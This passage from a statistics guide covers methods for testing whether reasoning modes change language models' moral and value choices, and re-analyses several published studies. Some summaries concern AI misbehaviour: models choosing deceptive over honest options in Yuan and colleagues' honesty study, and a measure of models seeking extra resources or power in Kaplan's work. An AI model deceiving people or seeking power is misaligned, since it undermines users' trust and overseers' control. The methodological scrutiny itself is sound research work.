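| Shuffling within items | Something changed on these ten dilemmas | 0.047 |
| Fisher, on each moved dilemma | This dilemma changed | 0.0055, or 0.027 after Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Paired t | Dilemmas of this kind change on average | 0.17 |
| Sign-flip or Wilcoxon | Dilemmas of this kind tend to move in one direction | 0.5 |

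These results are compatible. There is good evidence that reasoning changed the model's choices on two dilemmas, but two out of ten are too few to predict reasoning's effect on another ten. The experimenter could look for a feature the two dilemmas share and write new dilemmas to test whether it explains the change.

The range of dilemmas covered by a significant t-test depends on what the experimenter varied. If every dilemma uses the same prompt template, the result supports a claim only about dilemmas in that template, because wording can affect a model's responses. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) found that GPT-4's success at counting the items in a list differed significantly between two wordings of the same request.

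### Resampling items and stories

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by randomly drawing a new set of items from the original set, with replacement, and recalculating the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these average differences form the interval. Each drawn item should keep all its samples from both modes. Also resampling answers within each item would count the sampling noise twice.

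In the ten-item example, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0.35, while the t-test interval runs from −0.07 to 0.35. The bootstrap interval can't go below zero because none of the observed differences is negative, although other dilemmas might well have produced negative ones.

If several items are versions of one story, the experimenter should resample whole stories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether two models seek extra resources or power, using 30 basic questions, each in six paraphrases. Kaplan resampled whole questions, treating the 30 questions rather than the 180 paraphrases as the independent units.

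In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Position*, 2025) found that bootstrap and normal-theory intervals are both too narrow for small data sets. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. When two models answered the same questions, only Bayesian intervals had the right coverage in small samples. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary and recommends the normal approximation for large sets of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions, so the disagreement matters mainly for experiments with a few hundred questions or fewer, which includes most value experiments.

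These simulations used one right-or-wrong answer per question. The shortfall may be smaller in a value experiment, because averaging ten samples per item produces smoother data and the t-test uses a wider margin than the normal approximation when items are few. Reporting a t-based or Bayesian interval alongside a bootstrap one would still be sensible with fewer than about 100 items.

The normal approximation can fail completely for a single item in one mode. If the model chooses A in all ten samples, the approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent samples, runs from 72% to 100%. Their Bayesian alternative, which uses a uniform prior on the choice probability, gives almost the same range.

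### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression analyses every sample but takes account of which item it came from. For item i, let pᵢ be the probability of choosing A, and let M be 1 in thinking mode and 0 in non-thinking mode. The model is

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁M + uᵢ + vᵢM

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. The item intercept uᵢ allows the model to favour A more on some items than on others. The item slope vᵢ allows reasoning to have a different effect on each item, and β₁ is the average effect on items of this kind.

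Leaving out the slopes reintroduces pseudoreplication. In the ten-item example, each dilemma has 10 or 11 choices of A when both modes are combined, so a regression with only item intercepts would estimate no variation between items and give p = 0.048, the same as pooling. With slopes, the regression can detect that reasoning had a very different effect on two of the dilemmas, although ten items are too few to estimate this variation well.

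Published analyses differ in whether they let the effect of the condition vary between questions. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) included intercepts and slopes for each question when it tested whether telling a Gemma model to lie changes how often it reasons. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) studied whether models give different moral judgments in groups than alone. It compared three regression structures, but none let the group effect vary between dilemmas. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) used only intercepts and checked its results with standard errors clustered by scenario, which is a reasonable safeguard if there are many scenarios.

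The software sometimes cannot estimate the variation between items and sets it to zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. This happened in a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), even though the simulated data contained clusters of related questions. The regression became an ordinary one and showed no clustering. An experimenter who gets a singular fit should report it and use a test of per-item differences instead.

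Log-odds are hard to interpret. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a choice probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 to only 0.98. A paper should therefore report the predicted change in percentage points as well as β₁.

A paired t-test is simpler than regression and usually sufficient when items have equal numbers of samples and only the mode varies. Regression is more useful when items have unequal numbers of samples or when the experimenter also varied the wording, option order or temperature.

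### One answer per item

McNemar's test suits experiments where each item has two options and gets one answer in each mode, either a single sample or the majority answer from several samples. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the test for binary outcomes.

The test uses only the items on which the modes disagree. Suppose thinking changes 12 of 100 verdicts from B to A and 3 from A to B. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.035, the same as getting 3 or fewer heads, or 12 or more, in 15 coin tosses. Chandrahas uses this exact calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and a chi-square approximation for 25 or more. With the counts above, the chi-square statistic would be (|12 − 3| − 1)² / (12 + 3).

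McNemar's test detects whether verdicts shift more in one direction than the other, so it can miss instability. If eight verdicts had changed one way and seven the other, p would be 1, even though 15 verdicts had changed. Checking whether 15 changes are more than chance would produce requires comparing them with the same-mode baseline. The test also can't reach significance with five or fewer disagreements, since even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063.

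The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to three or more options. It compares how many items each option gains with how many it loses. Suppose that in each of 100 scenarios a model allocates a kidney to Patient A, to Patient B or at random, and turning thinking on changes 25 verdicts as follows.

| Verdict without thinking | Changes to A | Changes to B | Changes to random |
|---|---|---|---|
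| A | – | 2 | 12 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 |
| Random | 3 | 1 | – |

Patient A loses 14 scenarios and gains 5, a net loss of 9. Patient B loses 7 and gains 3, a net loss of 4. The random option therefore gains 13. Only two of these three net changes are free to vary, so the test uses A and B:

χ² = dᵀS⁻¹d, with d = (9, 4)

S contains the variances and covariances of the two net losses. Each variance is the option's losses plus its gains (19 for A and 10 for B), and the covariance is the negative of the number of changes between A and B (−4). This gives χ² = 8.06 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.018. The test doesn't show which option is responsible for the difference, so the experimenter should report the net change for every option.

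The McNemar and Stuart–Maxwell tests both require independent items, so treating ten samples of one item as ten items would again be pseudoreplication. With repeated samples, it's better to keep the share of each item's samples that chose a given option and use the tests described earlier, one option at a time if there are several.

### Claims about models in general

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes repeated answers from one model as draws from that model's distribution, since they share the same training and parameters. They are therefore not equivalent to answers from different people, and a claim about models in general needs several models, with one difference between modes calculated for each.

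*EMNLP* tested two claims. A paired t-test on Qwen3-235B showed that turning reasoning on made the model give more harmful responses. A Mann–Whitney test, the unpaired counterpart of the Wilcoxon test, compared seven reasoning models with seven others and found higher moral-development scores among the reasoning models. The second comparison covers more models but can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the groups.

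*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, is better designed to support a general claim because it ran each of seven models in both modes. The models rated on a five-point scale whether a patient was responsible for a harmful behaviour, for the resulting disease and for being denied a transplant. For each question, the paper applied a Wilcoxon test to the seven models' average changes.

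| Responsibility for | Average change with thinking | p |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | +0.11 | 0.469 |
| The disease | +0.36 | 0.047 |
| Being denied a transplant | +0.56 | 0.016 |

Seven differences have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of signs. The most extreme result, with all seven in the same direction, gives p = 2/128 = 0.016. The result for being denied a transplant is therefore the strongest this test can produce with seven models, however large the changes. For the disease question, the p-value of 0.047 means that one model moved in the opposite direction to the other six, by the second-smallest amount.

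Holm's correction for three questions multiplies the p-value of 0.016 by 3 and the p-value of 0.047 by 2, giving 0.047 and 0.094, so only the result for being denied a transplant remains significant. If the study had asked a fourth such question, even a unanimous result would not have been significant, since its corrected p-value would have been 4 × 2/128 = 0.063.

The seven models also may not be independent. Hosseini and colleagues call them families, but they come from four companies: two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and one from Google. Models from the same company may share training data and methods. If each company counted as one observation, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/16 = 0.125. The study is therefore better evidence of a consistent effect among these seven models than of an effect in all models.

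The paper used a pooled chi-square test for the decision about who gets the kidney. Thinking raised the share of random allocations from 81.5% to 88.0% (χ² = 34.17, p < 0.001). Each of the seven models made 180 decisions per mode, so this test treats 2,520 decisions as independent. According to the paper, two models were mainly responsible for the shift. Patient A's share fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro and from 58.9% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4-mini. The other five models chose Patient A at most 5% of the time in either mode.

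The two models chose Patient A 79 fewer times with thinking, or 6.3% of the 1,260 decisions in each mode. That is nearly as large as the total 6.5-point rise in random allocations. As in the ten-item example, a pooled test has detected a change concentrated in a few units. If the other five models hadn't changed, a sign-flip test across all seven would give p = 0.5. The chi-square result is compatible with a large effect on two models and little or no effect on the rest.

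The pooled p-value may be too low even for a claim about these seven models. Each model's 180 decisions per mode came from ten conversations of 18 scenarios, in which earlier answers remained visible. When Hosseini and colleagues presented each question separately, random allocations fell from 83% to 64%, so the conversation influenced the choices. If decisions in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.3, the chi-square value would shrink by a factor of 1 + 17 × 0.3 = 6.1, to 5.6, and p would rise to about 0.06. The actual correlation could be higher or lower. Comparing conversation averages instead of individual decisions would avoid the problem.

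Hosseini and colleagues recognise that treating ten near-identical answers as ten observations is a mistake. They base their main claims on averages for each model configuration. They also report a small effect size for the chi-square test, a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Correcting for multiple comparisons

An experiment with five models and four value questions has 20 tests, one for each combination. If reasoning had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

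Comparing four effort levels pairwise takes six tests, just as comparing four models does. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference 19% of the time without correction. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, reduced this rate to 4%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which extends the paired t-test to more than two conditions, kept the rate at 5% by testing all four models at once. An experimenter with four effort levels can start with that test and compare pairs only if the result is significant.

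A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including those the paper doesn't report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' exam scores and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, corrected only for the eight comparisons between neighbours, which lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0063. Correcting for all pairs is safer, because the results determine which models are neighbours.

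Holm's procedure suits a value experiment with a few main claims, where an error in any one of them would be serious. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for searching many dilemmas for ones to study further. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends specifying the set of comparisons before collecting data, because trying more prompts and settings is so easy.

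The choice of test needs the same discipline. In the ten-item example, p ranges from 0.0055 to 0.5 depending on the test. An experimenter who ran every test and then wrote a claim to fit the lowest p-value would have made multiple comparisons without disclosing them.

### Claims of no difference

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that reasoning has no effect. The paired t-test on the ten dilemmas gave a p-value of 0.17, but its confidence interval includes an increase of 35 percentage points.

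An equivalence test can support a claim that any effect is too small to matter. The experimenter first chooses bounds, such as −5 and +5 percentage points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a version with two tests, one of whether the data rule out a difference of −5 points or lower, and another of whether they rule out +5 or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that the difference lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside them.

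Combining this with an ordinary test of whether the difference is zero gives four possible conclusions. All figures in the table are in percentage points. The first three rows use 100 items, and the last uses the ten-item example.

| Mode difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion with a bound of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 to 3.8 | −2.4 to 4.4 | No difference large enough to matter |
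| 2 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.4 to 3.6 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| 9 | 6.2 to 11.8 | 5.6 to 12.4 | A real difference, large enough to matter |
| 14 | −3.1 to 31.1 | −7.1 to 35.1 | Undetermined |

The experimenter has to set the equivalence bound before seeing the results, or they could widen it until the confidence interval fits inside. When there is no theoretical basis for choosing a bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. The meaning of "no difference" then depends on the study's budget, so a value experiment should use a practical standard where possible, such as how many users in 1,000 would receive different advice.

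To claim that reasoning doesn't change individual choices, the experimenter should set the bound on the mean squared difference, because opposite changes can't cancel out once they are squared. If the upper end of its confidence interval is below 0.01, the typical change per item is less than 10 percentage points.

Finding equivalence in one reasoning mode doesn't establish equivalence in the other. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful, and fixed equivalence bounds in advance. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three quarters. With reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased.

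### Reporting effect sizes and intervals

Reports should give the difference between modes in percentage points, with a 95% interval, before any p-value. The interval has to match the scope of the claim. It should reflect variation across samples if the claim is about these particular items, across items or stories if it is about items of this kind, and across models if it is about models in general. Readers also need the number of samples, items, stories and models, because "1,000 samples" could mean one sample from each of 1,000 dilemmas or 100 samples from each of ten.

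For a single item, Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of two shares into an interval for their difference. On each of the two dilemmas that moved from 2/10 to 9/10, the difference is 70 points, with an interval from 27 to 87. The experimenter can be confident that the choice changed but knows only roughly by how much.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) combined this interval with a minimum effect size. It counted a model as swayed by wording only if the share of safe choices changed by at least 10 percentage points and the interval excluded zero. The 120 runs for each wording came from only four scenarios, so the intervals describe the effect of the wording in those scenarios, not the effect of gain and loss wording in general.

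A report of an average should also show how much the items differ. A plot of every item's mode difference would show that the 14-point average in the ten-item example comes from two dilemmas. Publishing the individual responses is more useful still, because readers can then repeat the analysis with the unit their own question requires. Madur released the raw responses from all five models along with the code.

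## Checking published comparisons step by step

Madur's study of moral verdicts is one of the better published comparisons because each model had the same weights and prompt in both modes. It also gives enough detail for a reader to check the main results by hand.

### Design and results

Madur wrote 100 scenarios: 15 trolley problems, 25 questions about areas of morality such as fairness and loyalty, 10 contemporary dilemmas such as gene editing and autonomous weapons, and 50 variants of 20 base stories. Five models judged whether an action was permissible, three times per scenario in each mode. Of the 3,000 calls, 37 failed or returned an unreadable answer, too few to have changed many majority verdicts.

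The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the models could not reason in their visible answers before choosing.

| Model | Temperature | Mean reasoning tokens | Majority verdicts that flipped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 33 | 1% | 0–3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Default | 84 | 6% | 2–11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 532 | 1% | 0–3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 912 | 8% | 3–14% |
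| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 2,639 | 9% | 4–15% |

Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, or about two sentences, so its single flip is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. The two models that reasoned most also flipped most, but five models are too few to attribute this to reasoning length when they also differ in training, temperature and effort setting.

Three of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but that isn't evidence of an effect, because noise also produces flips. The right comparison is with the same-mode baseline.

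### Comparing the flips with the noise

Within a single mode, the verdict varied among the three samples on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. These counts include every scenario where any of the three samples disagreed, whereas Qwen3.5's 9 flips are scenarios where two majority votes disagreed. Noise alone makes two majority votes disagree at most two thirds as often as it makes three samples disagree, so subtracting 7 from 9 doesn't give the number of verdicts that reasoning changed.

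If the samples typically split on seven scenarios in each mode, noise would produce fewer than five flips on average. Qwen3.5's nine flips and DeepSeek's eight are above that average, GPT-5.5's six are slightly above it, and the single flips for Claude and Gemini don't indicate an effect. Madur gives only the range of 0 to 7, so readers would have to calculate the margin for a particular model from the released responses.

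For the three models at temperature 0, however, variation within a mode is a poor measure of noise. Suppose that at an ordinary temperature a model would answer "permissible" 60% of the time on each of 20 scenarios, with or without reasoning. At temperature 0, non-thinking mode might answer "permissible" on all 20. Thinking mode would follow one reasoning trace per scenario. If those traces led to each verdict about as often as ordinary ones do, about eight scenarios would come out "not permissible", and repeat runs would mostly reproduce the same traces and verdicts. The experimenter would see about eight flips and almost no variation within either mode, even though reasoning had left the probability of "permissible" at 60% on every scenario. DeepSeek's result could have arisen this way.

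Madur's paraphrase pairs offer a rough check, since rewording a scenario can change the answer even under greedy decoding. Ten pairs, each tested on five models in two modes, give 100 comparisons, and the verdict changed between wordings in six. Switching on reasoning changed 25 of 499 verdicts, or 5%. Only two of the paraphrased scenarios were among those on which the models disagreed, so rewording might change more verdicts on a typical scenario in the set. On this evidence, reasoning changed the models' verdicts about as often as rewording did.

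### Why agreement rose on the disputed scenarios

Madur also measured agreement between the models. Five models form 10 pairs, so a unanimous verdict gives 10 agreeing pairs, a 4–1 split gives 6 and a 3–2 split gives 4. With thinking off, the models were unanimous on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. On those 21, the average rose from 5.4 agreeing pairs to 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. A Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.026.

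The problem is how the 21 scenarios were chosen. Anything selected for an extreme result tends to be less extreme when measured again, because the first result was partly due to chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose four models always answer "permissible" on 30 scenarios, and a fifth answers "permissible" half the time at random. In the first run, the fifth model dissents on about 15 scenarios, where 6 of the 10 pairs of models agree, and joins the others on about 15, where all 10 pairs agree. In a second run with nothing changed, it dissents on about half of each group, so both groups average about 8 agreeing pairs. Agreement rises from 6 to about 8 on the scenarios that were disputed in the first run and falls from 10 to about 8 on those that were unanimous.

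In Madur's data, agreement rose on the disputed scenarios with thinking enabled, while four of the 79 unanimous scenarios gained a dissenting model. Madur interprets the rise as a benefit of reasoning and the four new splits as a drawback, but noise alone would move both groups in these directions.

Comparing all 100 scenarios avoids the problem because they weren't selected by their results, and the clear improvement seen on 21 scenarios almost disappears. Agreement rose on ten scenarios and fell on eight (the four disputed ones and the four that had been unanimous). If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 81% of the time. The average number of agreeing pairs per scenario rose from about 9.0 to 9.1. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

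Reasoning may still have brought the models together on some dilemmas, and a second non-thinking run would help to check. If agreement on the same 21 scenarios also rose to about 6.7, noise would explain the whole increase. If it stayed at 5.4, reasoning would be the better explanation. The second run would need a temperature above zero or slightly reworded scenarios, because greedy decoding would mostly repeat the first run's answers, so regression to the mean wouldn't show up.

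Madur notes that the p-value of 0.026 for this result would not remain significant after correction for roughly 20 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.52. The 95% interval for the rise in alpha on the disputed scenarios runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Three of the 21 scenarios are versions of one story, and grouping them raises the p-value to 0.038. Madur also notes that the perfect agreement on the 79 scenarios results from how they were selected, and calls the rise on the others directional rather than confirmed.

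Each model also labelled its verdict with an ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological, and the label changed between modes on 9% to 19% of scenarios. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But labels also varied more than verdicts within a mode, on 4 to 22 scenarios compared with 0 to 7. Noise alone should change labels more often, because there are six labels and only two verdicts.

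The other finding is that fewer stories got inconsistent verdicts when their demographic details were changed. Out of ten stories per model, the number with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Only the models that started worst improved, which is again what regression to the mean would produce. Across all five models, the total fell from 9 of 50 to 5 of 50. Even if no story went from consistent to inconsistent, four improvements out of four changes would give p = 0.125.

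### Three other comparisons

Researchers have also reported effects of reasoning on cooperation, honesty and political opinions. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play economic games. Yuan and colleagues studied dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions.

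| Study | Conditions | Settings | Repeats | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Mostly separate models with and without reasoning | Provider defaults | 100 per game | z-tests and t-tests | GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 games, o1 in 20 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Immediate answers and answers after reasoning, same model | Option probabilities from the model's scores, traces resampled at temperature 1 | Five traces per dilemma in the resampling test | How often reasoning made honesty more likely | Honesty more likely after reasoning in all model families |
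| Debevc and colleagues | Qwen3 in both modes, four model sizes | Recommended settings, different in each mode | 300 prompt versions | Bootstrap over models | Economic score 0.33 points further left with thinking |

### When the model or the prompt changes too

The cooperation result comes from a public goods game, in which each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pot that doubles and is shared equally. The gap in cooperation between GPT-4o and o1 is 76 percentage points, or about 17 standard errors, so sampling noise can't explain it. But they are different models, and differences in their training could have caused the gap.

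Li and Shirado tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on. Its cooperation in this game fell from 99 of 100 to 93. The paper's z-test gives p = 0.030 for these counts, while Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few refusals to cooperate, gives 0.065. The evidence is much stronger in the dictator game, where the model decides how many of its 100 points to give away. The average gift fell from 41.0 points to 32.1, a drop of about eight standard errors. That is too large to attribute to sampling noise, and both modes used the default temperature. But the drop is far smaller than the headline gap and comes from one wording of one game.

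The paper also tested GPT-4o with prompts that made it reason, which keeps the model constant. Cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when GPT-4o had to write 15 reasoning steps. In another test, GPT-4o answered and was then told to reflect on its answer and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%. These drops are also too large to be noise, but in the second test, the request to answer again may have implied that the first answer was wrong. Since nearly all first answers were cooperative, almost any changed answer would lower cooperation. A control that asked GPT-4o to answer again without reflecting would separate the effect of reflection from the effect of being asked again.

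A difference between models found with one prompt wording can disappear with another. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that the reasoning model o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in the trolley problem 99.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. Himmelreich repeated their test with more models and wordings. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, endorsed pulling the lever 99% of the time on the original prompt, and GPT-4o did so every time when the prompt described the scenario in full. The original gap was therefore not a general effect of reasoning.

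Results were less consistent for the footbridge version, in which saving five people requires pushing someone to their death. With the scenario written out, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of answers and o3 in 43%, while the two non-reasoning models never did. When asked whether pushing is "morally permissible", the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time and o3 only 9%. An experimenter who compared only GPT-4o-mini and o3 could have reported an effect of reasoning in either direction, depending on the wording.

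The prompts in the honesty study also differ, because the model is told to deliberate in only one condition. Yuan and colleagues took dilemmas where reasoning had changed the answer and forced the model to choose at each point in the trace. The instruction to reason had often moved the answer to honesty before the model wrote any reasoning, so at least part of the effect comes from the instruction. A better non-thinking condition for this design would include the instruction to deliberate but force an immediate answer.

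### When the more common answer looks more stable

The main chart in the honesty study counts how often reasoning raised the probability of the honest option. This count can favour honesty even if reasoning does nothing. Suppose the model chooses honesty with probability 0.8 on every dilemma, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the experimenter reads 0.8 directly from the model's scores. With reasoning, the experimenter reads the probability at the end of a single trace, when the model is nearly certain, so it is close to 1 after 80% of traces and close to 0 after the rest. Reasoning would appear to increase honesty on 80% of dilemmas and decrease it on 20%, although the average is 0.8 either way. The average change in probability, which the paper also plots, doesn't have this bias, so it is the better measure.

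A similar problem affects the paper's claim that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. When Yuan and colleagues resampled the traces, initially deceptive answers flipped much more often than initially honest ones.

If a model answers each of 100 dilemmas honestly with probability 0.8 in every sample, the first sample gives about 80 honest answers and 20 deceptive ones. In a second sample, about 16 of the 80 honest answers become deceptive, a flip rate of 20%, and about 16 of the 20 deceptive answers become honest, a flip rate of 80%, even though both samples come from the same distribution.

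The ratio doesn't depend on all dilemmas being alike. When both samples come from the same condition, swapping their order changes nothing, so flips in the two directions are equally common on average. Dividing by the number of first answers of each kind gives

flip rate from deception / flip rate from honesty = share of honest answers / share of deceptive answers

If 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers will flip four times as often as honest ones when resampled, whatever happens inside the model. The resampling result is therefore not separate evidence that deception is unstable. This argument doesn't affect the paper's other evidence for that claim, which includes measurements of the model's internal activations.

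The basic finding that models become more honest after reasoning is more likely to hold. It appeared in three families of open models and on two sets of dilemmas, and its direction was nearly always the same whether the honest or the deceptive option came last. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, although raising the reasoning level from low to high made almost no further difference. Because the prompt also changed, it remains uncertain how much of the increase in honesty is due to the reasoning itself.

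### When settings differ and the shift is small

Debevc and colleagues' political comparison used the same models and matched prompts with thinking on and off. Thinking moved Qwen3's economic score left by 0.33 points on a scale from −10 to 10, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.56. On the social scale, the average shift was 0.20 points towards the libertarian end, but its interval included zero, and Qwen3-8B moved the opposite way from the other three sizes.

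Temperature, top-p and the token limit all differed between the modes. The paper acknowledges this and attributes the shift to each mode's complete set-up rather than to reasoning. The mismatch matters more for Qwen than it might for another model. In a separate test with immediate answers, Debevc and colleagues found that temperature affected scores much more for the Qwen3 models than for Google's Gemma 3 models.

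The interval is also less reliable than it looks because it comes from resampling only four models. Even if all four had moved the same way, a sign-flip test would give p = 0.125. The shift is small compared with other influences on the score, such as changing the questionnaire's language, which often moved it by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The economic shift may be real, but it is too small to attribute to reasoning until someone repeats the test with matched settings.

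Thinking also made the scores more consistent across prompt versions. The spread on the social scale was smaller with thinking in all 24 combinations of model and assigned political persona, typically by 44%. Qwen's recommended temperatures for the two modes differ by only 0.1, so this result is more likely to appear again in a test with matched settings, although the different token limits could contribute to it.

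### When a floor hides a difference

*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested whether positive or negative accounts in the prompt changed how often Qwen3-32B made the less cautious of two choices. It avoided a common mistake by measuring each reasoning mode against its own baseline.

| Condition | Less cautious choices, non-thinking | Less cautious choices, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No accounts | 39.4% | 33.3% |
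| Negative accounts | 15.0% | 3.1% |
| Positive accounts | 70.6% | 88.1% |

Positive accounts raised the rate by 31 percentage points without thinking and 55 with it. If the errors in the two modes are independent or positively correlated, the intervals around these effects imply a standard error of at most about 10 points for the 24-point gap, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the modes only in the positive condition would have understated the gap at 17.5 points, because the baseline rate was lower with thinking.

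Negative accounts lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 24 points without thinking and 30 with it. The 6-point difference was not significant (p = 0.387), but it could not have been much larger, because the rate with thinking started at 33.3% and could fall by at most 33.3 points. Negative accounts reduced the odds of a less cautious choice by a factor of about 15 with thinking and less than 4 without. Thinking may therefore have increased sensitivity in both directions, though a test in percentage points could detect the increase in only one. When rates are this close to 0% or 100%, a logistic regression on the individual samples would be a sensible second check.

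### An improved rerun

Madur's full experiment cost about $30 in API charges, or one cent per call, and Madur estimates that a version with ten samples per mode would cost about $100. Adding another non-thinking run to that version would bring the total to 15,000 calls, which would cost $150 at the same average price, and probably less because the extra calls generate no reasoning traces. The rerun could work as follows.

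1. Give each model every scenario 30 times: ten times in thinking mode and ten times in each of two separate non-thinking runs. Shuffle all the calls together.
2. Run Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two models with the most flips, at the temperature and top-p recommended for thinking mode in all three runs. Both are open-weight models, so the experimenter can choose these settings.
3. Keep Claude and GPT-5.5 at their defaults and report them separately as comparisons at default settings. Label Gemini's two conditions "minimal" and "low" thinking.
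4. Use two wordings of each scenario, with five samples of each in every run, so that no result depends on one phrasing.
5. Record the system fingerprint that OpenAI's API can return with a response, which identifies the server configuration. Himmelreich, who had no fingerprints with which to investigate the shift in GPT-4o's answers between two dates, recommends this.
6. Use the first non-thinking run only to identify disputed scenarios. Measure agreement on them in the second non-thinking run and in thinking mode, and compare those two figures.

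The last step removes the selection problem. Suppose agreement on the disputed scenarios is 5.4 in the first non-thinking run, 6.5 in the second and 6.7 with thinking. Regression to the mean would account for 1.1 of the 1.3-point rise and reasoning for at most 0.2. If agreement in the second run were 5.5 instead, nearly all of the rise would be due to reasoning.

The main result for each model should be the average mode difference, with an interval that groups scenarios from the same story. It should also include the corrected mean squared difference, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Madur's 100 scenarios would have 80% power to detect an average shift of about 5.5 percentage points, assuming the variances from the earlier sample-size example and the same effect of reasoning on every version of a story. Adding 100 new, unrelated stories would double the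 API cost to $300 and reduce the detectable shift to about 3.7 points.

A single regression could combine the models, as in *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power. *PowerBench* analysed refusals by eight models at three reasoning levels in a mixed-effects regression that let the effect of reasoning vary between models. The regression gave each prompt its own intercept but not its own reasoning effect, which a rerun of Madur's study should add. *PowerBench* also reported excluding 31 of 18,432 responses, 29 of them from a single model, so readers can see where missing answers could matter.

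If money remains, a higher effort level is worth adding for at least one model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models 285 prompts at several effort settings, with four fresh samples of each, and counted how often they put protecting a particular subject ahead of the overall consequences. More reasoning lowered that rate in several models, but not steadily. MiniMax's rate was slightly higher at low effort than with thinking off, and another model's rose between its high and xhigh settings. A test of only two levels could therefore miss an effect or get its direction wrong. Sampling 100 scenarios ten times each at one more level adds 1,000 calls per model, or about $50 if each long trace costs five times the average call.
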